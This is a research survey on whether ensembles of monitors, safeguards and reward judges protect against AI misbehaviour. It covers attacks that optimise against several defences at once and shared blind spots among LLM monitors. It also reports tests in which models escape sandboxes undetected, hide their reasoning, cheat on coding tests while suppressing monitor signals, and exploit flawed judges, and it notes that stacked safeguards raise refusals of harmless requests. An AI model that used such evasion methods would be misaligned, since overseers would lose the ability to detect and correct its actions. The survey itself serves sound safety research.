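Meng, Su and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*. They blamed the earlier failures on using too few weak defences, although the specialist ensemble had 21 classifiers. Their system, which they described again in *ATHENA* (2020), used 72 defences for handwritten digits and 22 for colour photographs in 100 categories. Each defence transforms the image, for instance by rotating it or removing noise, and passes it to a classifier trained on images transformed the same way. The ensemble then takes a vote or averages the classifiers' outputs.

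How well the system worked depended on what the attacker knew about it.

| What the attacker knows | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unprotected classifier | Digits | Accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 99% in the best case, and from 83% to 97% in the case with the smallest gain |
| The ensemble's answers to 100–5,000 queries | Photographs | Altered images ended up 1.4 to 16 times as far from the originals as without the defence |
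| Every defence and the voting rule | Photographs | The attack fooled the vote with 7% of images under a tight limit on distortion and 72% under a loose one |
| Every defence and the voting rule | Digits | Accuracy fell from 99% to 6% under the loosest limit |

The ensemble's most impressive results come from tests against attackers who did not know it existed. Attackers with full knowledge of the ensemble could still succeed, but their attacks took much longer. The strongest attack took 34 seconds per photograph, 170 times as long as an attack on the unprotected classifier, and about ten minutes per image of a digit. The successful images were also heavily distorted, which is an obstacle for the attacker if anyone looks at them.

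Those results may overstate how much the defences hinder an attacker. Meng and colleagues built these images with a fast, simple method that He and colleagues had warned can fail where slower ones succeed. In a separate test with a more thorough method, the attack succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more of the defences, without distorting the images more.

Meng and colleagues also added a detector, the one that He and colleagues had found to be the weakest of their three. It caught about 90% of the successful attacks on digits, but the attack was not designed to fool it. The result therefore doesn't show how the ensemble and detector would fare against an attacker who optimised against both.

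### Ensembles attacked since 2024

These experiments used small image classifiers and the attacks of their day, but the dispute has continued with newer ones. A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which combines what a classifier's inner layers detect in noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, had withstood several of the best available attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that its randomness and its way of combining outputs hid the information those attacks use to find helpful small changes to an image. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced its accuracy from 48% to 14% on one set of photographs and from 62% to 11% on another.

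*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) finds that attacks within the permitted limit on image changes weaken the ensemble but leave it with "non-trivial" robustness. The first version of the evaluation had reported almost none, because a bug allowed much larger changes than the test permitted. The paper adds that images which fool a strong version of the ensemble often mislead people too. In those cases, the attack has arguably changed what the image shows rather than exploited a flaw in the classifier. Similarly, if an AI alters a harmful act until it looks harmless to every monitor, the act may no longer be harmful.

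It is unclear how much extra work each added monitor creates for an attacker. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) analyses an attacker who must fool a classifier without setting off any of several monitors. The attacker gets stuck when every small change that would help it also pushes some monitor over its threshold. A larger change or a different starting point may still work. In tests with up to three monitors, the results levelled off rather than growing steadily with each added monitor, and the paper does not claim that more monitors require more effort from the attacker.

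Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a larger ensemble as a whole. They placed seven safeguards around a small language model, including a filter for improbable text, two activation probes and a guard model (a second language model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers). Any one safeguard could block a request. They used an attack that took the safeguards into account to seek answers to 100 harmful requests, and ran it three times.

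| Safeguards | Attack succeeds |
|---|---:|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six without the guard model | 65% |
| Those six together, predicted from separate attacks | 47% |
| Those six together, attacked directly | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven together | 2% |

The 47% prediction is the share of requests for which the attack beat each of the six safeguards separately. The direct attack succeeded more often. Part of the gap is probably due to chance, because the attack is random and the prediction counts a request as blocked if the attack failed in any one of six separate runs. Even so, more than half of the predicted improvement over the best single safeguard disappeared when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

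This is a hard case for ensembles, since five of the six safeguards had no measurable effect on this attack when used alone. The guard model provided nearly all the protection. The attack succeeded 3% of the time against the guard model alone and 2% against the full ensemble, a difference too small to mean anything. The guard model did worse against a different attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests. That attack got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

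The extra safeguards still made the model refuse more harmless requests. Of 100 such requests written to resemble the harmful ones, the unprotected model refused 8, the model with only the guard refused 26, and the model with all seven safeguards refused 83. Those 83 included 23 that no single safeguard had made it refuse.

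## Do today's AI monitors share blind spots?

An adversary that optimises against a whole ensemble looks for acts that every monitor misses. Developers can try to reduce the number of such acts by building the monitors from different language models, or by giving them different kinds of evidence, such as an agent's actions, its written reasoning or its internal activity. Researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, but almost always on ordinary questions rather than harmful behaviour. Studies of the different kinds of evidence mostly measure how well each kind works by itself.

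### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The study used only shared errors because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. The data came from a public Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's public HELM leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions).

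| Leaderboard | Average pair gives the same wrong answer | Rate if models picked wrong answers at random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because many questions have a plausible wrong answer that even otherwise unrelated models tend to pick. But these errors are still shared, just as programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model fail together on hard inputs.

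Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy with a formula that compares agreement with chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. An older measure, error consistency, uses this formula and counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

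Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas error consistency counts them as agreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer according to its probabilities. CAPA's estimate of chance agreement assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so a tempting wrong answer also raises CAPA.

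Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models from 20 providers on ten sets of questions and corrected for the effect of tempting answers. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer, then subtracted the agreement this would produce. Their measure is better for showing whether two models are unusually alike, but it discounts the errors that nearly all models share, which a developer cannot avoid by choosing a different pair.

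### Does a different developer or architecture help?

Choosing monitors from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two HELM models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8. When both models in a pair were wrong, those that shared neither company nor architecture still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance.

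Some apparently unrelated models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a developer who had picked them for diversity would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found, surprisingly, that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Using a Gemma model to audit the others' verdicts reduced neither the share of incorrect verdicts nor the overlap in errors. The largest gain, 10 points, came from replacing a judge with a team whose errors overlapped little with the judge's (error consistency 0.34). The smallest gain, 3 points, came from the team with the most overlap (0.65). These figures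 come from only six set-ups and two judges. The useful difference in this experiment was that one model was reluctant to commit to a verdict and the other was decisive. In monitors, this might amount to little more than a difference in thresholds.

The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 questions. It finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. A forecast's error is usually the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. All forecasters' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which raises the correlation. If two people forecast fair coin tosses, and their guesses varied independently around 50% with a standard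 deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. A correlation near 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike, and the comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from similar events.

Developers could also measure diversity directly instead of inferring it from company names. Tieman and Markou collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' texts compress together than separately, after removing the effects of length and character frequencies. Models whose texts shared less structure had somewhat fewer wrong answers in common on the unrelated test questions. Under majority voting, the most diverse teams of five gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other teams of similar accuracy.

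For an any-alarm rule, the more relevant figure is how often all five models are wrong at once, and diversity reduced that by only 0.39 questions per 100. Tieman and Markou think the benefits are modest partly because the models differ little, even across 20 providers. They suspect the models are alike because they were trained on similar data with similar methods, and perhaps also on one another's outputs.

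### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with their own measure. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often. That is several times the effect of coming from the same company. A developer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore end up with monitors whose errors are more alike than those of weaker models.

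The cause of this trend is unclear. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions models still get wrong does not explain much of it. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, may not be enough to restore diversity.

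Faulty answer keys could account for part of the similarity between accurate models' errors. If the key to a question is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. If 2% of the keys were wrong, these questions would make up about 4% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 50%, but about 20% for a model that scores 90%. The models would then look more alike as accuracy rose, even if they had no weakness in common.

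### Monitors that resemble the agent

Monitors can also share blind spots with the agents they watch, since developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes.

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models to hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions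 of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

Kim and colleagues explain how shared errors distort a judge's scores. A judge accepts a model's wrong answer when it would make the same mistake, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong.

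The same mechanism could operate when an agent does harm by mistake. If the agent wrongly judges a command to be harmless, a monitor built from a similar model may do the same. The mechanism may not apply to deliberate harm, because the agent and the monitor may both recognise the act as harmful. Similarity could still help the agent predict the monitor's mistakes, but marking exam answers does not test this.

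### From wrong answers to missed harm

The 60% from HELM measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An operator of monitors needs to know the joint miss rate, which is how often two monitors are both wrong about the same harmful act. The HELM figure doesn't measure this. Agreement on wrong answers also tells the operator little, because a monitor's verdict is usually either alarm or no alarm, so two monitors that both misjudge a harmful act always give the same wrong answer.

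Error consistency does bear on that question. The table shows what different values of it would mean for two monitors that each miss 20% of harmful acts, if developers measured it only on harmful acts.

| Error consistency | Both monitors miss |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.34 | 9% |
| 0.65 | 14% |
| 1 | 20% |

The two middle values are only examples, taken from the lowest and highest results in the fact-checking experiment. Monitors might overlap more or less than fact-checkers because their instructions, training and evidence differ.

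The fusion rule also affects how much shared errors matter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is only weak support for an any-alarm rule because luck inflates the figure. With four options per question, 15 models guessing independently at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. An any-alarm rule would also accumulate the false alarms of all 15 models.

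None of these tests involved an adversary that seeks out the failures the monitors share. High similarity between monitors is a reason to expect that an act that gets past one will get past the next, but low similarity is a weaker reason to expect that the next will catch it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the two better image detectors shared only about half of their misses, yet an attack on the whole ensemble succeeded.

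### Monitors that read different evidence

Monitors that read different channels could differ more fundamentally than monitors that only use different models, because an action monitor has no access to what appears only in the reasoning, whichever model it uses. How much protection this gives depends on the state of each channel.

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assessed the channels through 25 expert interviews and a literature review. In summarizing the report, Taylor describes written reasoning as the most informative signal at present, but one under significant pressure. Monitoring actions alone provides a baseline that works when harmful acts are obviously incriminating but is insufficient by itself. Methods that examine internal activity are a promising backstop. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but the more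 advanced methods are too immature for most safety-critical uses.

The evidence on the two channels that monitors read as text has since become less encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still treated models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. That December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote that many properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

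凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's tests, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

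Action monitoring weakened as well. UK AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, so the rate has not risen steadily. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that action monitors work better when an agent must take many visible steps to do harm.

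A model's internal activity might still contain what its written reasoning leaves out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has become more concerned about monitors that read only outputs and reasoning, because models now leave more of their thinking unwritten. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can therefore add evidence where the text is uninformative, but an operator cannot yet rely on them if the other channels fail.

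### Can one cause weaken several channels?

General improvements in capability are a plausible common cause. Pachocki and colleagues studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control their written reasoning. Models that predicted text better after initial training reasoned better without writing, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text generated by other models could both increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

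As models get better at reasoning without writing it down, they leave less evidence for the reasoning monitor. This could also weaken the action monitor, since an agent that can plan without writing may choose less conspicuous actions and leave no written plan to explain them. Both channels declined in the same generation of models, which fits this account, but better knowledge of computer systems alone could have produced the extra sandbox escapes.

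Monitors of internal activity should suffer less from this change, because unwritten thinking still takes place in the network. But Taylor wants researchers to measure whether reinforcement learning changes how models represent concepts internally, and whether this makes it harder to train monitors that read those concepts. If so, the training that gives a model more control over its written reasoning might also make its internal activity harder to interpret.

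Monitors can also share blind spots because they use the same model, even when they see different evidence. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a language model to review an agent's actions and another copy to review its reasoning. If the model can't identify why a certain change to a database is dangerous, both copies may miss the danger. Using different models would help only to the extent that their errors differ.

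Two channels can also weaken together without developing the same blind spots. If two monitors' miss rates both rise from 20% to 40%, their joint miss rate rises from 4% to 16% even if their misses remain independent. If both monitors start missing the same acts, it could reach 40%. From the decline in each channel's performance, we can infer that the ensemble has probably become weaker, but not by how much. In May 2026, Taylor listed which monitoring approaches are likely to fail together as one of the questions most worth researching.

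## What happens when a model is trained against several judges at once?

Training can lead an AI system to give bad answers that its monitors miss, even if the system doesn't intend to evade them. In reinforcement learning, a model gives several answers to each question, a judge (a program or model) scores how good they are, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge wrongly approves certain bad answers, training makes those more likely too.

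Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a judge's flaws a small language model would exploit first. A flaw can earn rewards only if the model already gives the relevant kind of bad answer now and then and the judge approves it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated the flaw's exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share that use the flaw × share of those that the judge approves

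Suppose a model gives 256 answers per step. If 2% of them use one flaw and the judge approves 60% of those, training rewards about three such answers per step. If 0.5% use another flaw and the judge approves 90% of those, training rewards about one. The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and the first flaw it exploited always had the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge approved most often in only six of the 12 runs. The researchers had to add examples of the bad answers to the model's earlier training because the original model almost never produced them.

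Lyu and colleagues used one judge at a time, but their formula suggests how much adding judges could help. If an answer needs the approval of three judges, and each independently approves a flaw 60% of the time, exposure is almost two thirds lower than with one judge. The gain shrinks if the judges share errors, as it does with monitors.

### Reward models and overoptimisation

Many of these judges are reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. A reward model only approximates what people want. Overoptimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the reward model's score while the true quality of the answers falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a judge that is merely generous doesn't cause overoptimisation, because a fixed bias shifts all the scores by the same amount.

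Having people grade every answer is expensive, so researchers often measure true quality with a larger "gold" reward model, a method that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They can optimise against the ordinary judge in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* answers and the judge picks one, which leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores are used to train the model, usually with a drift penalty that lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour.

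### Mean, minimum and disagreement penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining judges' scores:

- The mean is the average score.
- The minimum is the lowest score.
- The penalised mean is the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement.

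High scores mean "good" here, so the minimum corresponds to the any-alarm rule for monitors, and the mean corresponds to the sum rule. The table shows three invented answers scored by three judges, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: no judge is wrong | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: one judge is wrong | 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
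| C: all judges are wrong | 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean ranks B above A because of one judge's error. The minimum and the penalised mean correct this because the other two judges disagree with that judge. All three rules rank C first, although it is the worst answer.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can reveal an error like the one in C. Three judges might all give an answer an 8 because it deserves an 8, or because it deserves a 2 and they all overrated it by 6. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer.

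High disagreement doesn't even mean that an ensemble is inaccurate. As with the sum rule for monitors, averaging *k* judges shrinks only the independent part of their errors, so the variance of the mean's error is the shared variance plus 1/*k* of the individual variance. Disagreement reflects only the individual part:

expected disagreement = individual variance × (k − 1) / k

Suppose five judges have a shared error with a variance of 1, and each also has an individual error with a variance of 1. Their expected disagreement is 0.8, and the error of their mean has a variance of 1.2. If they instead have no shared error and their individual errors have a variance of 4, they disagree four times as much, but the variance of their mean's error is only 0.8.

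Optimisation makes shared errors more harmful, because it selects the answers that the judges overrate most. Afrin and Shihab show that, if errors have roughly normal tails and no constant bias, the best-scoring of *K* answers is overrated on average by at most √(2*v* ln *K*), where *v* is the variance of the error in the judges' mean score. With the first set of judges and 100 answers, this limit is 4.3 for a single judge and 3.3 for the mean of all five. Adding more similar judges could not bring it below 3.0.

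Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about training. If the judges' errors are unbiased, adding judges brings the result ever closer to what training on the true reward would produce, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. The damage from errors in the reward can also grow exponentially as the drift penalty gets weaker.

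### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled the better answer in each of many pairs, and the researchers trained much smaller judges to predict those labels. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The five judges in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training.

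In best-of-*n* selection with up to 12,500 answers per question, the ensembles achieved gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average single judge did. With the reversed choices, the gain was up to about 75%. Using the mean score still led to overoptimisation in that case, but using the minimum or the penalised mean did not.

Under reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small drift penalty prevented it. A single judge needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers noticeably worse. With the reversed choices, disagreement among the judges grew about 2.5-fold when training used the mean, but only about 20% when it used the penalised mean. This suggests the model could exploit individual judges' errors when trained on the mean.

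These results may be too favourable to ensembles, because the gold standard was itself a reward model. If it overrated long answers, for example, and the judges learned to do the same, longer answers would have counted as better.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used judges trained on human choices and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They also varied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 judges per task. They then built some ensembles from five judges with different pretraining and others from judges that differed only in fine-tuning.

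All 25 judges were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about which answer was best. Given 16 summaries of the same online post, two of the largest judges ranked different summaries first 60% of the time if their pretraining differed and 43% of the time if it was the same.

The next table shows how well the largest judges did in best-of-*n* selection, choosing from 64 summaries per post or 32 assistant replies per conversation. Each ensemble averaged its judges' scores. The percentages show how often an even larger reward model scored the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the model that generated it.

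| Judges | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| One judge | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five that differ only in fine-tuning | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five that differ in pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

For summaries, the gain from using five judges more than doubled when the judges differed in pretraining. How their scores were combined mattered less than in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. Taking the mean usually worked as well as the alternatives, or nearly as well, and taking the minimum was generally worse. Under reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single judges and least common with ensembles whose judges differed in pretraining.

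Even with those ensembles, the models learned habits that all the judges overrated. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant replies in the human comparison data, but about half of the model's replies after training on the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. When the judges scored factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Summary length shows how this can happen. People had slightly preferred longer summaries in the comparison data, and the judges kept rewarding extra length even in summaries far longer than any in that data. Because the judges all made the same error, a penalty for disagreement could do little to correct it.

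### What later experiments changed

Newer experiments often use general language models as judges, including models from different developers. These judges differ from one another more than the judges of 2023 did, but they still share errors that training can exploit.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it with the average verdict of four judges from different model families, one of which was the model itself. Accuracy improved at first, but with prolonged training it fell while the reward kept rising. The same thing happened when the model was the only judge. In that single-judge case, showing the judge the correct answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. The outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires may therefore need to cover only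 a few cases.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) also trained models on their own verdicts about mathematics answers. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. A strict ensemble of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the errors that arose in this single-judge training. Training against the ensemble itself did not solve the problem.

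Several judges can still be better than one. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The ensemble chose a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges on average, and no rule for combining the judges' scores was clearly better than taking the mean. The answers came from a very small model that was right only about 3% of the time, so the test is weak evidence about capable models.

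*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures overoptimisation by comparing the training judge's scores with the unanimous verdicts of three frontier models, which come from different developers and are not used in training. This is a stronger check than a gold model from the same family as the judges. It can still miss an error that all three models share with the training judge, and the paper does not treat their verdicts as ground truth.

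Cost remains an obstacle to using ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that they often cost more to train or run, and describes cheaper versions in which the judges share most of one network or are averaged into a single model. Judges that share a network may also share more errors, given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared pretraining. Developers could instead spend the money on one stronger judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within a model family, models learned to exploit weaker judges faster than stronger ones.

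### When judges wrongly reject good answers

Judges can also reject the same good answers, which is the counterpart of a shared false alarm. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They made the judges strict so that the models would learn to abstain when unsure, but the judges also rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

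The models learned to avoid questions about the capitals of former states as a category. With a single strict judge, they refused to name between 53% and 98% of the former-state capitals they had known, on questions that were not in the training set. A majority vote of five judges was no better, with one model refusing 85% of these capitals and the other 95%, because the judges mostly rejected the same correct answers. Only 12 of the 750 training questions asked for a former-state capital that the model knew, and the loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

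Errors about individual answers had much less effect. When a judge wrongly rewarded an incorrect answer, the model memorised it for that question but hardly changed its behaviour on new ones. If monitors work the same way, an isolated mistake would do less damage in training than a mistake every monitor makes about a whole category of behaviour, whether they miss harmful behaviour or wrongly flag useful behaviour.

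### Does training on monitor verdicts remove harm or hide it?

Developers could train a model against its monitors by lowering its reward whenever its behaviour raises an alarm. This might make the model give up a harmful behaviour for good, whereas an operator who only monitors has to catch it every time. But the model might instead learn to avoid only the visible signs of the behaviour.

Suppose a model does harm in 100 of 1,000 sessions, and a monitor ensemble catches 95 of them. After the model is trained, the ensemble catches none. The table shows two possible explanations.

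| | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 100 | 95 |
| After training, if the model stops doing what the monitors catch | 5 | 0 |
| After training, if it switches to harm that the monitors miss | 100 | 0 |

The monitors' scores look the same in both cases, so only a separate check on the model's behaviour can distinguish them.

There is evidence for both outcomes. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites Baker and colleagues (2025) as showing that penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its written reasoning can suppress the visible evidence faster than the bad behaviour. In the paper's own experiment, three training runs that differed only in random seed all ended with a median suspicion score of zero, but the models cheated on coding tests in 9%, 13% and 93% of attempts. *Automated Subtle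 Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) found that a model allowed to practise against a safety screen for training data could eventually produce data that passed the screen and still made another model misaligned.

Training against a monitor has also produced honest models. Zhou and Tao describe experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) that trained models against monitors of their internal activity. The models became honest when the penalties for suspicious activity and for drift were both high enough. Cheating and evasion were common when the drift penalty was weak.

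Developers may be able to undo some of the concealment afterwards. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) starts with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. One form of further training raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 54.5%, but also increased the false alarm rate fivefold, to 20.1%. The paper's preferred method raised the share of genuinely correct solutions from 11.2% to 48.6%. Both methods also substantially reduced the cheating itself.

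Whether a model gives up a harmful behaviour or hides it may depend partly on how much reward it can earn without that behaviour. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. The model exploited the judge in seven of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy problems, where honest answers earned plenty of reward.

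## Which designs make an ensemble harder to evade?

Training and deliberate search can both lead an AI system to harmful behaviour that none of its monitors flags. Developers can reduce the amount of such behaviour available to find through a form of tailored diversity, in which they choose monitors so that a change that lowers one monitor's danger score raises another's.

### Conflicting demands

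Suppose an agent can surround a harmful command with routine work, and let *x* measure how much, from 0 to 1. One monitor scores how prominent the harmful command is, and another scores how much the agent did that nobody asked for:

first score = 0.9 − 0.6x

second score = 0.2 + 0.6x

Each monitor raises an alarm above 0.5. The agent evades the first only if *x* is at least 0.67 and the second only if *x* is at most 0.5, so no amount of routine work gets it past both. If the second score rose more slowly, as 0.2 + 0.4x, the agent could evade both with any *x* between 0.67 and 0.75. Raising both thresholds to 0.6 to reduce false alarms would also let it evade both, with *x* between 0.5 and 0.67. A conflict between the monitors therefore shrinks their joint blind spot, but eliminates it only if the second score rises fast enough for the thresholds in use.

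Developers can look for a conflict between two monitors by searching for harmful behaviour that scores low on one and checking whether the other's score rises. To find out whether the monitors still share a blind spot, they have to search for harmful behaviour that scores low on both.

These two tests can give very different impressions. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for images altered to fool a classifier. Part of its score measures whether the classifier's inner layers are consistent with one another. For 99.8% of 1,000 images that had already fooled the classifier, the small changes that would make the classifier's answer more wrong conflicted with those that would lower this part of the score. Yet an attack that pursued both goals usually succeeded. At a 5% false alarm rate, the system correctly classified or flagged only 21% to 23% of the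 attacked images.

The conflict that Yun and colleagues measured was local. On unaltered images, the two directions were nearly unrelated, which may have left the attack other ways to succeed. Combining two scores still helped under a different attack, where the system handled 34% of images correctly with both scores and 17% with either one alone. When the classifier had been trained on attacked images, the system handled 93% correctly under the first attack. A rival detector also did far better with that classifier, so the classifier accounts for much of the improvement.

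If evading one monitor doesn't interfere with evading the other, a second monitor may only add work for the attacker. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) tests two ways of detecting malware that communicates with its operator over encrypted connections, one based on the flow of traffic and the other on how the connection sets up its encryption. The combination kept some of its accuracy when the attacker forged only one kind of evidence, but almost none when the attacker forged both, which required forging 54 features instead of 15.

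Evasion can also conflict with the adversary's goal. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, examined two attacks on an earlier Anthropic safeguard. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other, so an attacker who got an answer would often have got a worse one. The researchers warn that new attacks could probably preserve more of the model's ability. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) notes that a stricter threshold can force attackers to give up more effectiveness to stay hidden, but also causes more false alarms.

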